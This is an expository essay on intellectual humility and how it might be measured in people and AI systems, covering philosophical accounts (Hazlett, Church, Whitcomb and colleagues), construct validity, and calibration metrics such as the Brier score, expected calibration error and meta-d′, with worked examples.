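# Intellectual humility and whether it can be measured, in people and in AI systems

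## What intellectual humility is and what measuring it would require

Intellectual humility is, roughly, the right stance towards the limits and fallibility of one's own thinking. Philosophers study it as a virtue and psychologists as a feature of personality, and since 2025 AI researchers have published scores for it in language models, the systems behind chatbots. These groups do not share a definition, but they tend to recognise the same examples. *Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) takes one from the writer Leah Hager Cohen. In a conversation among people one would like to impress, somebody mentions a book as if everyone knows it. People who have never heard of it usually narrow their eyes and nod thoughtfully, but Cohen's colleague "Mary", who is well read and very clever, says "I don't know that book."

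One way to measure the difference between Mary and the people who nod is to take the books each person does not know and calculate the share they admit to not knowing. This is better than counting how often each of them says "I don't know", because that count mostly reflects how much they have read, and someone who had read everything would score zero. To calculate the share, a researcher has to find out which books Mary knows without taking her word for it. The researcher also needs a second rate, because a person who says "I don't know" about every book, including the ones she has read, would get a perfect score on the first. Both rates come from one rather narrow kind of conversation. A researcher could instead give Mary a questionnaire, ask her colleagues about her, or have her put a probability on each thing she believes. Each method depends on some view of what humility is.

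### Where the idea comes from

Accounts of intellectual humility usually start with Socrates. In Plato's *Apology* he tells the court that the oracle at Delphi had declared nobody wiser than him. This puzzled him, since he was not aware of being wise, so he looked for someone wiser. The politician he questioned thought himself wise and was not, and Socrates decided that he had one small advantage over the man: "what I do not know I do not think I know either". The poets could not explain their own poems. The craftsmen are the most useful case for anyone who wants to measure humility, because they show that a person can know more than Socrates and still be worse at seeing where that knowledge stops. They knew things he did not, but they supposed that skill in a trade made them wise about other important matters.

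Philosophers now class intellectual humility as an epistemic (or intellectual) virtue. On the least controversial definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, such a virtue is a characteristic that promotes intellectual flourishing or makes for an excellent knower. Philosophers have long disagreed about which characteristics qualify. "Reliabilists" such as Ernest Sosa, whose work in the early 1980s began modern virtue epistemology, include faculties such as memory and perception. "Responsibilists" such as Linda Zagzebski mean character traits that people cultivate, such as open-mindedness and conscientiousness. Some philosophers see no need to choose, but the distinction matters for measurement. Counting how often a memory is right is more or less enough to assess it, but most writers treat humility as a character trait, and counting may not be enough for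 those because two people can behave identically for different reasons.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists began programmatic research on intellectual humility only in the 2010s, when several groups developed definitions and measures at about the same time. There are now over a dozen measures, and researchers use questionnaires far more than any other kind.

Intellectual humility is also called "epistemic humility", a phrase metaphysicians use for something else. Kant held that we have no knowledge of things in themselves. His modern successors defend a "Humility Thesis", which says that humans can never know certain intrinsic properties of matter, the ones that underlie the causal behaviour science can detect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* points out that this has no connection with humility in the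 moral sense. If the thesis is true, it applies equally to everyone, so there are no differences between people to measure.

### From a concept to a number

Researchers cannot observe intellectual humility directly, so they have to infer it from things they can observe. A property like this is called a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) draws on the social sciences to explain to computer scientists how researchers measure constructs. An operationalisation is the rule that says which observations count as evidence and how they become a number. A measurement model expresses that rule as a statistical relation between the construct and the observations. Jacobs and Wallach's plainest example is socioeconomic status. The crudest model equates a person's status with her income, which is wrong for an artist who earns very little but has a great deal of family money.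 Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists often treat the construct and the operationalisation as the same thing, which makes it hard to see where they differ.

Even measuring height involves a model, in which each reading is the person's true height plus an error. With an unbiased ruler, the errors scatter around zero, and the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average of even a million such reports would be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models to judge other models' output, follows the standard terminology in treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Humility questionnaires are open to a similar bias, because they also rely on people describing themselves on a point where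 they may wish to look good.

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when the same thing is measured again. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A model that inferred teaching quality from changes in pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Inconsistent humility scores are harder to interpret, because people's humility varies from one situation to another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites evidence that this variation within a person can be larger than the differences between people. If Mary's scores differed between Monday and Tuesday, the instrument might be bad, or she might have been among friends on Monday and in front of her head of department on Tuesday. Language models present a similar problem, because small changes in the wording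 of a question can change their answers.

Validity, the harder condition, requires that the number measure the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. Four of them matter most for humility, and Mary's rate of admitted ignorance is a convenient example for applying them.

- **Content validity** asks whether the operationalisation covers the whole construct and nothing besides. Mary's rate leaves out how she takes criticism, whether she defers to people who know more, and whether she ever changes her mind. Where people disagree about what the construct is, Jacobs and Wallach think it unlikely that any single operationalisation could cover it. Their practical advice is to state which understanding one is measuring.
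- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct. The catch is that measures with a common flaw also agree. Scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend would probably correlate nicely if they all counted arrests as crimes.
- **Discriminant validity** fails when the number moves with something it should not. In one American health-care model that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, the developers used the cost of patients' care to stand for their need of it. Only 18 per cent of the patients it picked out for extra help were Black, because Black patients had run up different costs from white patients with comparable needs. Mary's rate could fail in a similar way if it mainly reflected job security. "I don't know that book" is an easier sentence for a professor than for someone on a one-year contract.
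- **Predictive validity** is the power to predict relevant things that did not go into the number. If Mary's rate measures humility, it ought to tell us something about how readily she gives up a cherished belief on learning of good evidence against it. Whitcomb and colleagues list many predictions of this kind, and are careful to call them plausible rather than true.

AI researchers have generally not been strict about this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from leading conferences up to 2024. They recorded each benchmark's phenomenon, task, metric and claim. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. About 78 per cent of the articles defined their phenomenon, but nearly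 half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review predates the first humility scores for AI systems, but it is a reasonable guide to what to expect of a new benchmark before reading the details, and it suggests that a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures.

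*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that although a single benchmark may be poor, combining many separate measurements of one ability, using psychologists' formal models, should give a better estimate than any of them alone. That seems right for errors that differ between benchmarks, but combining scores doesn't remove an error that all the benchmarks share. If every humility benchmark counted phrases like "I may be wrong", the combined score would measure very precisely how often a model produces such phrases, rather than how humble it is.

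### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

The way of measuring humility with the clearest mathematics starts from credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain that a claim is true has a credence of 1, and someone who thinks it equally likely to be true or false has a credence of 0.5. Calibration is the match between credences and how often the claims are true. The notes *Proper Scoring Rules* give the example of a weather forecast, which is calibrated if it snows on 90 per cent of the days to which it gives a 90 per cent chance of snow.

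Suppose Mary makes ten claims, gives each of them 80 per cent, and six turn out to be true. Her calibration gap is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, on the side of overconfidence. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the credence and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. It is a penalty, so lower is better:

(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = (0.24 + 2.56) / 10 = 0.28

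Had she said 60 per cent each time, the score would have been:

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = (0.96 + 1.44) / 10 = 0.24

The saving of 0.04 is exactly the square of the calibration gap. The 0.24 that is left has a different source, which is that Mary gave her true claims and her false ones the same number. Imagine that she had some sense of which were which, and gave 80 per cent to five claims, four of them true, and 40 per cent to the other five, two of them true. She would again be perfectly calibrated, but her score would drop to 0.20. This further gain is due to resolution, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) treats the general version of this split. (Forecasters call the calibration part "reliability", which is unfortunate, as it has nothing to do with repeating a measurement.)

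Why square the distance? Because it makes honesty the best policy. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster can never lower her expected penalty by announcing something other than what she believes. It is strictly proper if every other announcement makes her expected penalty higher. For the Brier score this takes one line. If Mary believes q and announces p, her expected penalty is

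q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Mary's announcement does not affect the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so she minimizes her expected penalty by announcing what she believes. The plain distance between p and y lacks this property, though it looks just as sensible. If Mary believes 0.6, her expected penalty under that rule is 0.48 if she says 0.6 and 0.40 if she claims to be certain, so she does better by exaggerating. Brier wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) likewise recommends proper rules because they encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

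But a person can report his credences honestly and still lack humility. A man who sincerely gives 95 per cent to claims that are true half the time expects his best score from announcing 95 per cent, and his arrogance shows only when the outcomes are known. The Brier score also has a problem of discriminant validity, because it falls as knowledge grows. An expert who announces certainty on a hundred questions and gets 95 right scores 0.05, while a beginner who admits to having no idea and says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Ranking the expert above the beginner is fine when comparing forecasters, but it seems backwards as a measure of humility. The calibration gap on its own avoids that mistake, but anyone who knows roughly what share of the claims is true can bring the gap close to zero by announcing that share for every claim, without knowing anything about any individual claim.

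### Where the views divide

Much of the difficulty in measuring intellectual humility is that researchers disagree about what it is. In *Recent work on intellectual humility* (2021), the philosopher Ballantyne found the literature in "conceptual disarray". Some of the definitions he collected concern how people form and revise their opinions, others realistic self-assessment, and others a low concern for one's own intellectual importance. Many are mixtures, and he includes among them the account favoured by Whitcomb and colleagues, which defines humility as attending to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. He doubts that researchers have all been studying the same phenomenon. The scope of the trait is also unclear, since a person can be humble in general and dogmatic about one cherished belief. Because researchers agree on so little, there is no "gold standard" measure to compare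 a new one against, and when two instruments give different results, both may be working properly.

People also disagree about what behaviour would show humility. Mary's remark is public, but Ballantyne argues that humility lies in how a person privately handles evidence. Someone who hears a serious objection may look so embarrassed or frustrated that everyone present thinks she is arrogant, and then quietly revise her view. Conversely, La Rochefoucauld, the seventeenth-century writer of maxims, thought that pride is never better disguised than when it passes for humility. An evaluator can collect as many answers as she likes from a language model, but it is much less clear what would count as the model's private handling of evidence.

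Whether more humility is always better affects how it should be scored. Whitcomb and colleagues place humility between two vices: arrogance, which is too little attention to one's limitations, and servility, which is too much. They describe a student who hardly speaks in class because she wrongly thinks she has nothing to offer, and it would be odd to tell her to be humbler. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is still an open question whether one can recommend humility to people in a weak position. On a questionnaire that adds up points, the maximum score is best, whereas a calibration gap is best at zero and can be off in either direction. If humility is a mean, a measure has to be able to detect too much of it. Counting how often a system says "I don't know" can't do this, because a system that declines every question would get the highest score.

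## The view that humility is accuracy about one's own beliefs

The calibration gap is a suitable measure for anyone who thinks that humility lies between two vices and that both vices are mistakes about one's own beliefs. On this view, an arrogant person overestimates how well supported her beliefs are, a servile or diffident person underestimates it, and a humble person gets it about right. The philosophers who defend the view were mostly not thinking about scores, and the scores fit their definitions less exactly than one might expect.

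### Rating a belief as it deserves

Hazlett (2012), in *Higher-Order Epistemic Attitudes and Intellectual Humility*, came to his version of this view through a puzzle about disagreement. Julia believes in God and Maria does not. Each regards the other as equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about the question, and a long discussion has not resolved their disagreement. The philosopher Richard Feldman argues that Julia should now suspend judgment about whether her belief is reasonable, and that anyone who does so should also suspend judgment about God. Hazlett accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He thinks Feldman fails to distinguish believing that one's belief is unreasonable from having no view on whether it is. If someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns from a reliable informant that her coffee contained a drug that makes most people fail at such puzzles,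 she should give up her solution. But a baseball fan can sensibly believe that the Red Sox will win their division without having any view on whether he knows it. Hazlett thinks Julia's position is like the fan's, so she may go on believing in God.

Hazlett's account of humility is his answer to the obvious objection that this makes Julia dogmatic. He calls a person's attitudes to the standing of her own beliefs "higher-order epistemic attitudes". Examples are thinking that one knows something, thinking that one's evidence for it is poor, and suspending judgment on either point. On his account, intellectual humility is the disposition to adopt proper higher-order attitudes and avoid improper ones. He calls the vices dogmatism and timidity. Julia would be dogmatic if she insisted that hers was the reasonable belief, but continuing to hold it does not in itself make her dogmatic. Hazlett adds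 that the humble person adopts the proper attitudes in the right situations and in the right way. There is no virtue in sitting at home listing trivial things one knows, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, and someone who suspends judgment only for fear of offending people isn't being humble, even if her evidence calls for suspending it.

In *Implicit theories of intellectual virtues and vices*, Samuelson, Jarvinen and colleagues (2014) define humility more simply, as "holding a belief with the firmness merited". Arrogance is claiming to know more than one's evidence merits, and diffidence is claiming to know less. Whitcomb and colleagues call this definition a non-starter. They argue that believing things as firmly as they deserve is more or less the same as having justified beliefs, and that humility must be more specific. They treat Hazlett's version as a serious candidate because it covers only beliefs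 about beliefs.

Ian Church, who worked with Samuelson, replies in *The Doxastic Account of Intellectual Humility* (2016; "doxastic" means "to do with belief") that he doesn't mind if humility turns out to be a very broad virtue. But he drops firmness of belief from the account because of cases like Tim's. Tim is a hypochondriac who, whenever he has a headache, believes he has a brain aneurysm. Doctors have scanned his head and traced the pain to tension in his neck. Tim knows he has no good reason for the belief, but he can't shake it. He holds it far more firmly than it merits, yet it would be odd to call him arrogant when he sees the state of the evidence so clearly. Church concludes that humility depends on how much support a person takes a belief to have.

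Church then adds a clause for people who misjudge how well supported their beliefs are through no fault of their own. Suppose Aaron buys a cordless phone because it has excellent reviews, most of which were written by the manufacturer's bots. He overestimates the support for his belief that the phone is good, but any sensible shopper would do the same. On Church's final definition, humility is accurately tracking, consciously or not, how much support one could blamelessly take one's beliefs to have.

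### From the view to the numbers

Church and Barrett (2016), in a chapter also called *Intellectual Humility*, draw the view as a graph. The horizontal axis is the support a belief has, and the vertical axis is the support its holder thinks it has. Humble people's beliefs lie along the diagonal, with arrogance in the upper left corner and diffidence in the lower right. Psychologists who study confidence already use nearly the same graph, a "calibration curve" that plots the share of answers that are right against the probability that people gave them. This is why the accuracy view is the easiest one to turn into numbers. A researcher needs questions with known answers and a statement of confidence for each answer, but doesn't have to find out anything about motives or feelings.

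Suppose Mary, the colleague who admits to not knowing a book, judges ten statements true or false. She is 90 per cent confident in five of her judgements, and all five are right. She is 70 per cent confident in the other five, and two of those are right.

The simplest score is signed overconfidence, which is the calibration gap with its sign kept:

0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1

A positive number suggests arrogance and a negative one suggests diffidence. But opposite errors cancel, as when Mary was underconfident by 0.1 about the first five verdicts and overconfident by 0.3 about the rest.

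Expected calibration error, which AI researchers often report, avoids this. One groups the answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and share right in each group while ignoring its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

(5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.2

We can't tell from this number which vice Mary leans towards, so it is best to report both. The number also depends on how we group her answers, and in a small group the share of right answers is largely luck. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes an older version that squares the gaps, which is the calibration part of the Brier score.

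Neither number measures resolution. One way to measure it is to calculate how often a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Mary has seven right verdicts and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and the other six are ties, so her score is 18/21, or 0.86. A perfect score is 1, and she would score 0.5 if her confidence had nothing to do with being right.

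Psychologists call this the "area under the type 2 curve". They choose a cut-off, count every confidence above it as high, and plot the share of right answers given with high confidence against the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. Moving the cut-off traces a curve, and the area beneath it equals the probability just described. "Type 2" refers to telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones, and "type 1" to telling true statements from false ones.

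The area goes up when the questions get easier. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from several laboratories. The area was larger for easy tasks than for hard ones, with an average effect size of about 2.3, where psychologists usually count 0.8 as large. A person who took an easy quiz and then a hard one would therefore seem to have lost a good deal of self-knowledge, even if it hadn't changed.

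The usual remedy is meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Imagine a memory test in which a person has seen half the words before. Every word feels familiar to some degree. The old words feel more familiar on average, but the two ranges overlap. She answers "old" whenever the feeling is strong enough. The quantity d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from H, the share of old words that she calls old, and F, the share of new words that she calls old:

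d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If she calls 84 per cent of the old words old and 16 per cent of the new ones, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. If she became more willing to say "old", the shares might rise to 98 and 50 per cent, and d′ would still be about 2. So d′ reflects how well she can tell the words apart, however willing she is to say "old".

Meta-d′ is the equivalent measure for confidence. If someone with a d′ of 2 used all her evidence when she rated her confidence, her ratings would follow a predictable pattern, with high ratings mostly on right answers and low ones mostly on wrong answers. Real ratings may be less informative, so researchers work out what d′ an ideal rater would need to produce the ratings they observe. That value is meta-d′. If it is 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau take to mean that she lost 30 per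 cent of the evidence she had for her decisions when she judged how sure to be.

This ratio is probably the best attempt so far to separate how well people know their own minds from how much they know about the question. Rahnev found that it hardly depends on difficulty (an effect size of about −0.2). He also tested its validity by altering a few per cent of the ratings, lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. All 17 measures he tested, including this ratio, fell as they should. But the ratio is not very reliable when the measurement is repeated. Among 70 people who did the same kind of task on six days, its reliability from one day to another was only 0.42, even with 400 answers a day, compared with above 0.86 for average confidence. So, at least on two-choice laboratory tasks, people's general level of confidence looks like a stable trait, much more so than their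 ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Part of that difference is no doubt noise in the ratio, but it is still a problem for the view that humility is a lasting feature of character.

Resolution can't be the whole of humility on the accuracy view. Fleming and Lau mention a person who rates every answer low because of "an overly shy or humble personality". They treat this as a bias that interferes with measuring self-knowledge, and they recommend measures that filter it out. But for Hazlett or Church, a general tendency to rate one's beliefs too low is one of the two vices, so filtering it out would remove half of what they want to measure. Measuring humility therefore also requires an overconfidence score, which has to come from many separate answers. Fleming and Lau point out that if someone rates her memory as 8 out of 10 and then does badly on a memory test, nobody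 can tell whether she is reluctant to give herself a low mark or doesn't know how bad her memory is.

These numbers all compare confidence with truth, whereas Hazlett and Church define humility by how much support a belief has. Truth is a reasonable substitute for support over many ordinary questions, because well-supported beliefs are mostly true. It is a poor substitute where the evidence misleads people, so a quiz full of trick questions would make Aaron and every other sensible shopper look arrogant. The numbers fit Hazlett's account even less well. Julia may be exactly as confident that God exists after talking to Maria as she was before, while her opinion of that belief's standing changes. A researcher who asked only for her confidence would miss the change, and would also have no answer key.

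People may not always have probabilities to report, because they seem to hold some beliefs as simply true or false. *Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief* reports studies in which people were humbler about the political and moral beliefs they held as matters of probability, even after accounting for how extreme those beliefs were. But people who were humbler in general were no more inclined to hold beliefs this way. The studies don't establish whether thinking of a belief in terms of probability makes a person humbler about it. If it does, asking for percentages might make people a little humbler than they were before the test.

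The psychologists Don Davis and Joshua Hook worried that parts of Church's account might be impossible to measure. They called it a "goldilocks definition" because it makes humility the "just right" combination of several things, including whether false evidence has misled the person. Church answers that the real world is messy and that ease of measurement should not drive definitions. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that a calibration test measures a simplified version of his view.

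### Two judges

Take ten statements, half of them true. The first judge gives every statement a 50 per cent chance of being true. The second judge gives 90 per cent to each of the five true statements and 10 per cent to each of the five false ones. The first is perfectly calibrated, since half of the statements that she put at 50 per cent are true. The second is off by 0.1 in both of his groups, because all the statements he put at 90 per cent are true and none of those he put at 10 per cent are. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, come out the other way round:

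First judge: (10 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.25

Second judge: (10 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.01

To apply the other measures, we have to turn the probabilities into verdicts. When the second judge gives a statement a 10 per cent chance of being true, he is in effect 90 per cent confident that it is false. The first judge has to guess, and we can suppose she gets five right.

| Measure | First judge (always 50%) | Second judge (90% or 10%) |
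|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.1 |
| Signed overconfidence | 0 | −0.1 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Area under the curve, true against false statements | 0.5 | 1 |
| Area under the curve, right against wrong verdicts | 0.5 | no value |
| Ratio of meta-d′ to d′ | no value | no value |

Calibration error and the Brier score give different answers about which judge better knows what they do not know. The first judge, who has no idea which statements are true and does not claim to, has the lower calibration error, but the second has a much lower Brier score. Fleming and Lau give a formula in which the Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus the squared calibration gap, minus resolution. This gives 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25 for the first judge and 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.25 = 0.01 for the second. The second judge's whole advantage comes from resolution, which here measures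 how well he separates true statements from false ones. That shows he knows more about the subject, but it is not evidence that he knows more about himself.

The measures designed to capture self-knowledge don't help either. The second judge got everything right, so his d′ is infinite and there are no wrong verdicts to compare his confidence on. The first judge's d′ is zero, so measures that divide by d′ are undefined.

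Ten statements are too few, and of the wrong kind, to settle the matter. The second judge knew whether each one was true, so he had no chance to show whether he can recognise his own ignorance. His gap of 0.1 is also poor evidence of diffidence, because someone whose verdicts each have a 90 per cent chance of being right will get all ten right about 35 per cent of the time. The first judge may know exactly where her knowledge stops, or she may say 50 per cent about every statement, even easy ones. A better test would mix easy statements with hard ones. If the first judge went up to 99 per cent on the easy ones, and the second came down to 50 per cent on the obscure ones, both would have shown that they can tell what they know from what they don't.

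Church and Barrett similarly say that most people already do a reasonable job of rating beliefs that have overwhelming support or almost none, and that nobody deserves special credit for being sure that the external world exists. They do not say how accurate a humble person has to be. They lean towards judging a person by how many of her beliefs she rates well, rather than by how precisely she rates a few, but they want more data before deciding.

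A score also needs a zero point, and Simmons, Helming and colleagues (2023), in *Where is the golden mean of intellectual humility?*, reject using the average person. They propose either accuracy or whatever kind of self-assessment leads to successful inquiry. Most people are overconfident in typical studies, so someone with an average amount of overconfidence would count as humble if the standard were the average person, but as mildly arrogant if it were accuracy. The two proposed standards could also give different results, for example if a scientist needed to overrate her theory a little to spend ten years testing it. Ballantyne worries that if humility requires an accurate view of oneself, very few people will have it. This seems more of a problem for a definition that sorts people into humble and not humble than for a score, which comes in degrees.

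### Careless beliefs and bluster

Whitcomb and colleagues raise two objections to Hazlett's account, and both also apply to Church's. The first is that a person can be right about the standing of her beliefs no matter how she formed them. They imagine someone who routinely forms beliefs because she is badly unaware of her own errors and weak points, yet rates those beliefs correctly.

It is a little hard to see how anyone could manage this, but her friends might keep score and tell her that she is right about politics half the time. If she then puts every political opinion she has at 50 per cent, she is perfectly calibrated, even though she goes on picking up opinions wherever she finds them. Good resolution would be much harder, since she would have to know which of her opinions her carelessness had made unreliable. The objection is therefore very effective against treating a low calibration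 error as humility, but less effective against Hazlett and Church, who want people to be accurate about each belief. They could add that her fault is carelessness, which is a different vice from a lack of humility. But many people would expect a humble person who heard such a score to try to improve, and the accuracy view does not require that.

The second objection is that someone can have an accurate view of their own beliefs without being humble. A man might correctly believe that his opinions on current affairs are wholly unjustified, but still make pronouncements about economics and foreign policy, turn hostile when anyone questions him, and tear other people down to feel better about himself.

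Hazlett partly answers this. He distinguishes intellectual humility, a virtue of the mind, from "dialectical" humility, a virtue of conversation that consists in admitting that one may be wrong and the other person may be reasonable. In a sincere person each gives rise to the other, because her words match her thoughts. The blusterer is insincere, so he has intellectual humility without dialectical humility. This explains the case, but on this account he is still intellectually humble, which is not how most people use the phrase. When Samuelson and colleagues had several hundred online survey workers list, rate and sort the characteristics of an intellectually humble person, those characteristics included how she treats others as well as how she handles evidence.

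Church is not sure that the social side is part of humility. His example is tipping, which he understands to be an insult in China. A visitor who doesn't know this and tips generously will look like a jerk without being one. In the same way, a socially oblivious person may seem arrogant and still have "a heart of intellectual humility". This is a good defence of people who seem arrogant by mistake, but it doesn't excuse someone who blusters knowingly.

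The best reply is to add a condition on assertion, so that a humble person rates her beliefs accurately and also asserts them with no more confidence than that rating supports. Both philosophers could accept this without retracting anything, since Hazlett allows that humility may require more than he has described, and Church is prepared to treat his account as a necessary condition only. There are also independent reasons to think that humility governs what people say. Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Knowledge, Assertion and Intellectual Humility*, appeal to the value of humility to argue that knowing something does not always put a person in a position to assert it. Their later chapter, *Intellectual humility and assertion* (2020), is about the distinctive demands that humility places on how we communicate what we believe and know.

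The accuracy condition probably has to rule out understating the status of one's beliefs as well as overstating it. Hazlett's *False Intellectual Humility* discusses a kind of pretended modesty that conceals pride. An expert who is privately certain but says "I'm only guessing" misstates the status of her belief as much as someone who exaggerates it. But a rule strict enough to count this as a failure of humility would also count a good deal of ordinary politeness as one.

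Adding the condition creates other problems. The view is no longer only about accuracy, because its second condition requires honesty, and some of Church's critics had already told him that he was really describing intellectual honesty. The added condition also covers only what the man claims. If he stopped making pronouncements but went on sneering at other people's mistakes and comparing himself with them all day, he would meet both conditions.

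The blusterer is a bigger problem for measurement, because a calibration test relies on what people say about their confidence, and what he says differs from what he thinks. Suppose he takes a quiz with money at stake under a proper scoring rule, so that he does best by reporting what he thinks. He gives low figures, comes out well calibrated, and passes as humble. If he takes the same quiz in front of an audience with nothing at stake, he may announce 95 per cent every time and come out as very overconfident, although he doesn't believe those figures. A researcher could test him both ways and treat the difference as a measure of bluster. But she would then have to test each person in two settings, and much of the appeal of the accuracy view was that a single quiz would be enough.

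## The view that humility is owning one's limitations

Whitcomb and colleagues define intellectual humility as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and "owning" them, roughly as a recovering alcoholic owns his addiction. A man who pronounces on foreign policy while knowing that his opinions are unjustified is accurate about himself, but on this account he responds wrongly to what he knows.

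Besides poorly supported beliefs, their list of limitations includes gaps in knowledge (ignorance of current affairs), mistakes (forgetting an appointment), unreliable faculties (a bad memory), missing skills (being bad at maths) and flaws of intellectual character (a tendency to jump to conclusions).

### Noticing a limitation and owning it

Being properly attentive to a limitation means being disposed to have it come to mind when, and only when, the occasion calls for it. Someone with a poor memory should think of it before she testifies in court, but needn't at breakfast. The awareness can be implicit, and a humble person spends most of the day not thinking about herself.

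People can notice a limitation and still respond badly, so attention isn't enough. Whitcomb and colleagues think that owning a limitation involves thought, behaviour, motive and feeling, and they give an example of failure in each, in that order. A new associate dean recognises that he is terrible at budgets, overspends drastically, and then blames his staff or the recession. A woman accepts that she is bad at judging people's ages but would never admit it, and insists she is right whenever the subject comes up. A student agrees with his teachers that he can't follow elementary logic or construct an essay, but doesn't care. A prolific philosopher knows that his arguments are too loose and laughs this off as a cute quirk. People who owned these limitations would accept them and trace the bad results to them, admit them to others, want to do something about them, and feel some regret without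 turning on whoever pointed them out.

The right response to a limitation depends on the circumstances. A young person might try to get rid of a weakness that a very old person would do better to accept. The response may also take time. Baehr (2022), a co-author of the account, illustrates it in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility* with a scene from C. P. Snow's novel *The Search*. Arthur Miles, a scientist close to a breakthrough in crystallography, is checking his last four photographs when the third shows faint specks that his theory rules out. He wonders whether the film is false or the experiment a fluke, and tries one improbable assumption after another before he accepts that he must begin again. Baehr counts this as humility, although someone who saw only Miles's early reaction would probably have called it the opposite.

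Whitcomb and colleagues support their definition by listing nineteen things that people find it plausible to expect of a humble person and showing that ownership would explain each one. For example, a humble person should be readier to ask for help and less likely to take on a project she lacks the skills for. She should also tend to hold her beliefs with the confidence her evidence merits, because someone who watches for her own errors is more likely to notice when she is too sure. The accuracy view more or less equates humility with this match between confidence and evidence, but on the ownership view the match is only a likely effect of humility, so a small calibration gap is indirect evidence at best.

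Some of the expectations would be hard to test with a questionnaire. A humble person should be more concerned than other people about her intellectual weaknesses, but less anxious about them. Somebody who agrees with "My mistakes bother me" could be reporting concern or anxiety.

### Between arrogance and servility

On this account humility has a partner, proper pride, which is the same stance taken towards one's strengths. A properly proud person knows what she is good at, puts it to use and is glad of it. Each of the two vices can then arise in two ways:

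| Attention and ownership | Too little | The right amount | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of one's limitations | Arrogance | Humility | Servility |
| Of one's strengths | Servility | Proper pride | Arrogance |

Some writers would say that humility includes owning one's strengths as well as one's limitations. Whitcomb and colleagues disagree because of cases like a student who hardly speaks in class because she doesn't own her strengths. If humility included owning one's strengths, she wouldn't be humble enough, which sounds wrong. They would say she lacks proper pride.

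They also distinguish having the trait of humility from having it as a virtue. For example, a greedy manager at a company that values humility might acquire all the dispositions described above so that his employees will rate him highly for it and he will be promoted. On this account he really is humble, but his humility is not an intellectual virtue, because it doesn't come from an appropriate desire for things like truth and understanding.

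In *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2021) add a second difference, that a person can have too much of the trait. They argue that a very humble person may defer to people without asking whether they deserve it, just as a very benevolent person may give money to a charity without checking whether it does any good. To have the virtue, a person also needs the practical judgement to know when, how and towards whom to own their limitations.

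This changes who counts as humble. The original paper defined the trait as *proper* attentiveness, so anyone who overdid it was servile rather than humble. In the later paper, someone who overdoes it still has the trait and is humble to a fault. A scale on which more is always better could in principle measure the later trait, but not the original one or the virtue in either version.

### Humble and arrogant at once

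If humility concerns only limitations, a man could own all of his and still brag constantly about how clever he is. He would be both humble and arrogant. Whitcomb and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and reply that it can't happen to someone whose beliefs, desires and feelings are fully consistent. Suppose a woman's memory is better than that of 95 per cent of people. The same fact is both a strength and a limitation, because the other 5 per cent have better memories than she does. If she is consistent and takes the right view of one, she will take the right view of the other. Most people are not fully consistent, so Whitcomb and colleagues accept that humility and arrogance can coexist in them, and call the combination "all too humanly possible".

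Church is not satisfied, because he thinks a definition of humility should rule out being both humble and arrogant about the same thing. If a friend told you that Christopher was a kind, humble guy and then warned you that he was an arrogant jerk, you would think your friend had contradicted himself, not that Christopher must be less than fully rational. Church accepts that someone can be humble about astrophysics and arrogant about basketball.

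He adds that the account also lets a person be both humble and servile, if she owns her limitations but never thinks about her strengths. Appealing to consistency does not solve this problem, because a person can rationally overlook some of what follows from her beliefs.

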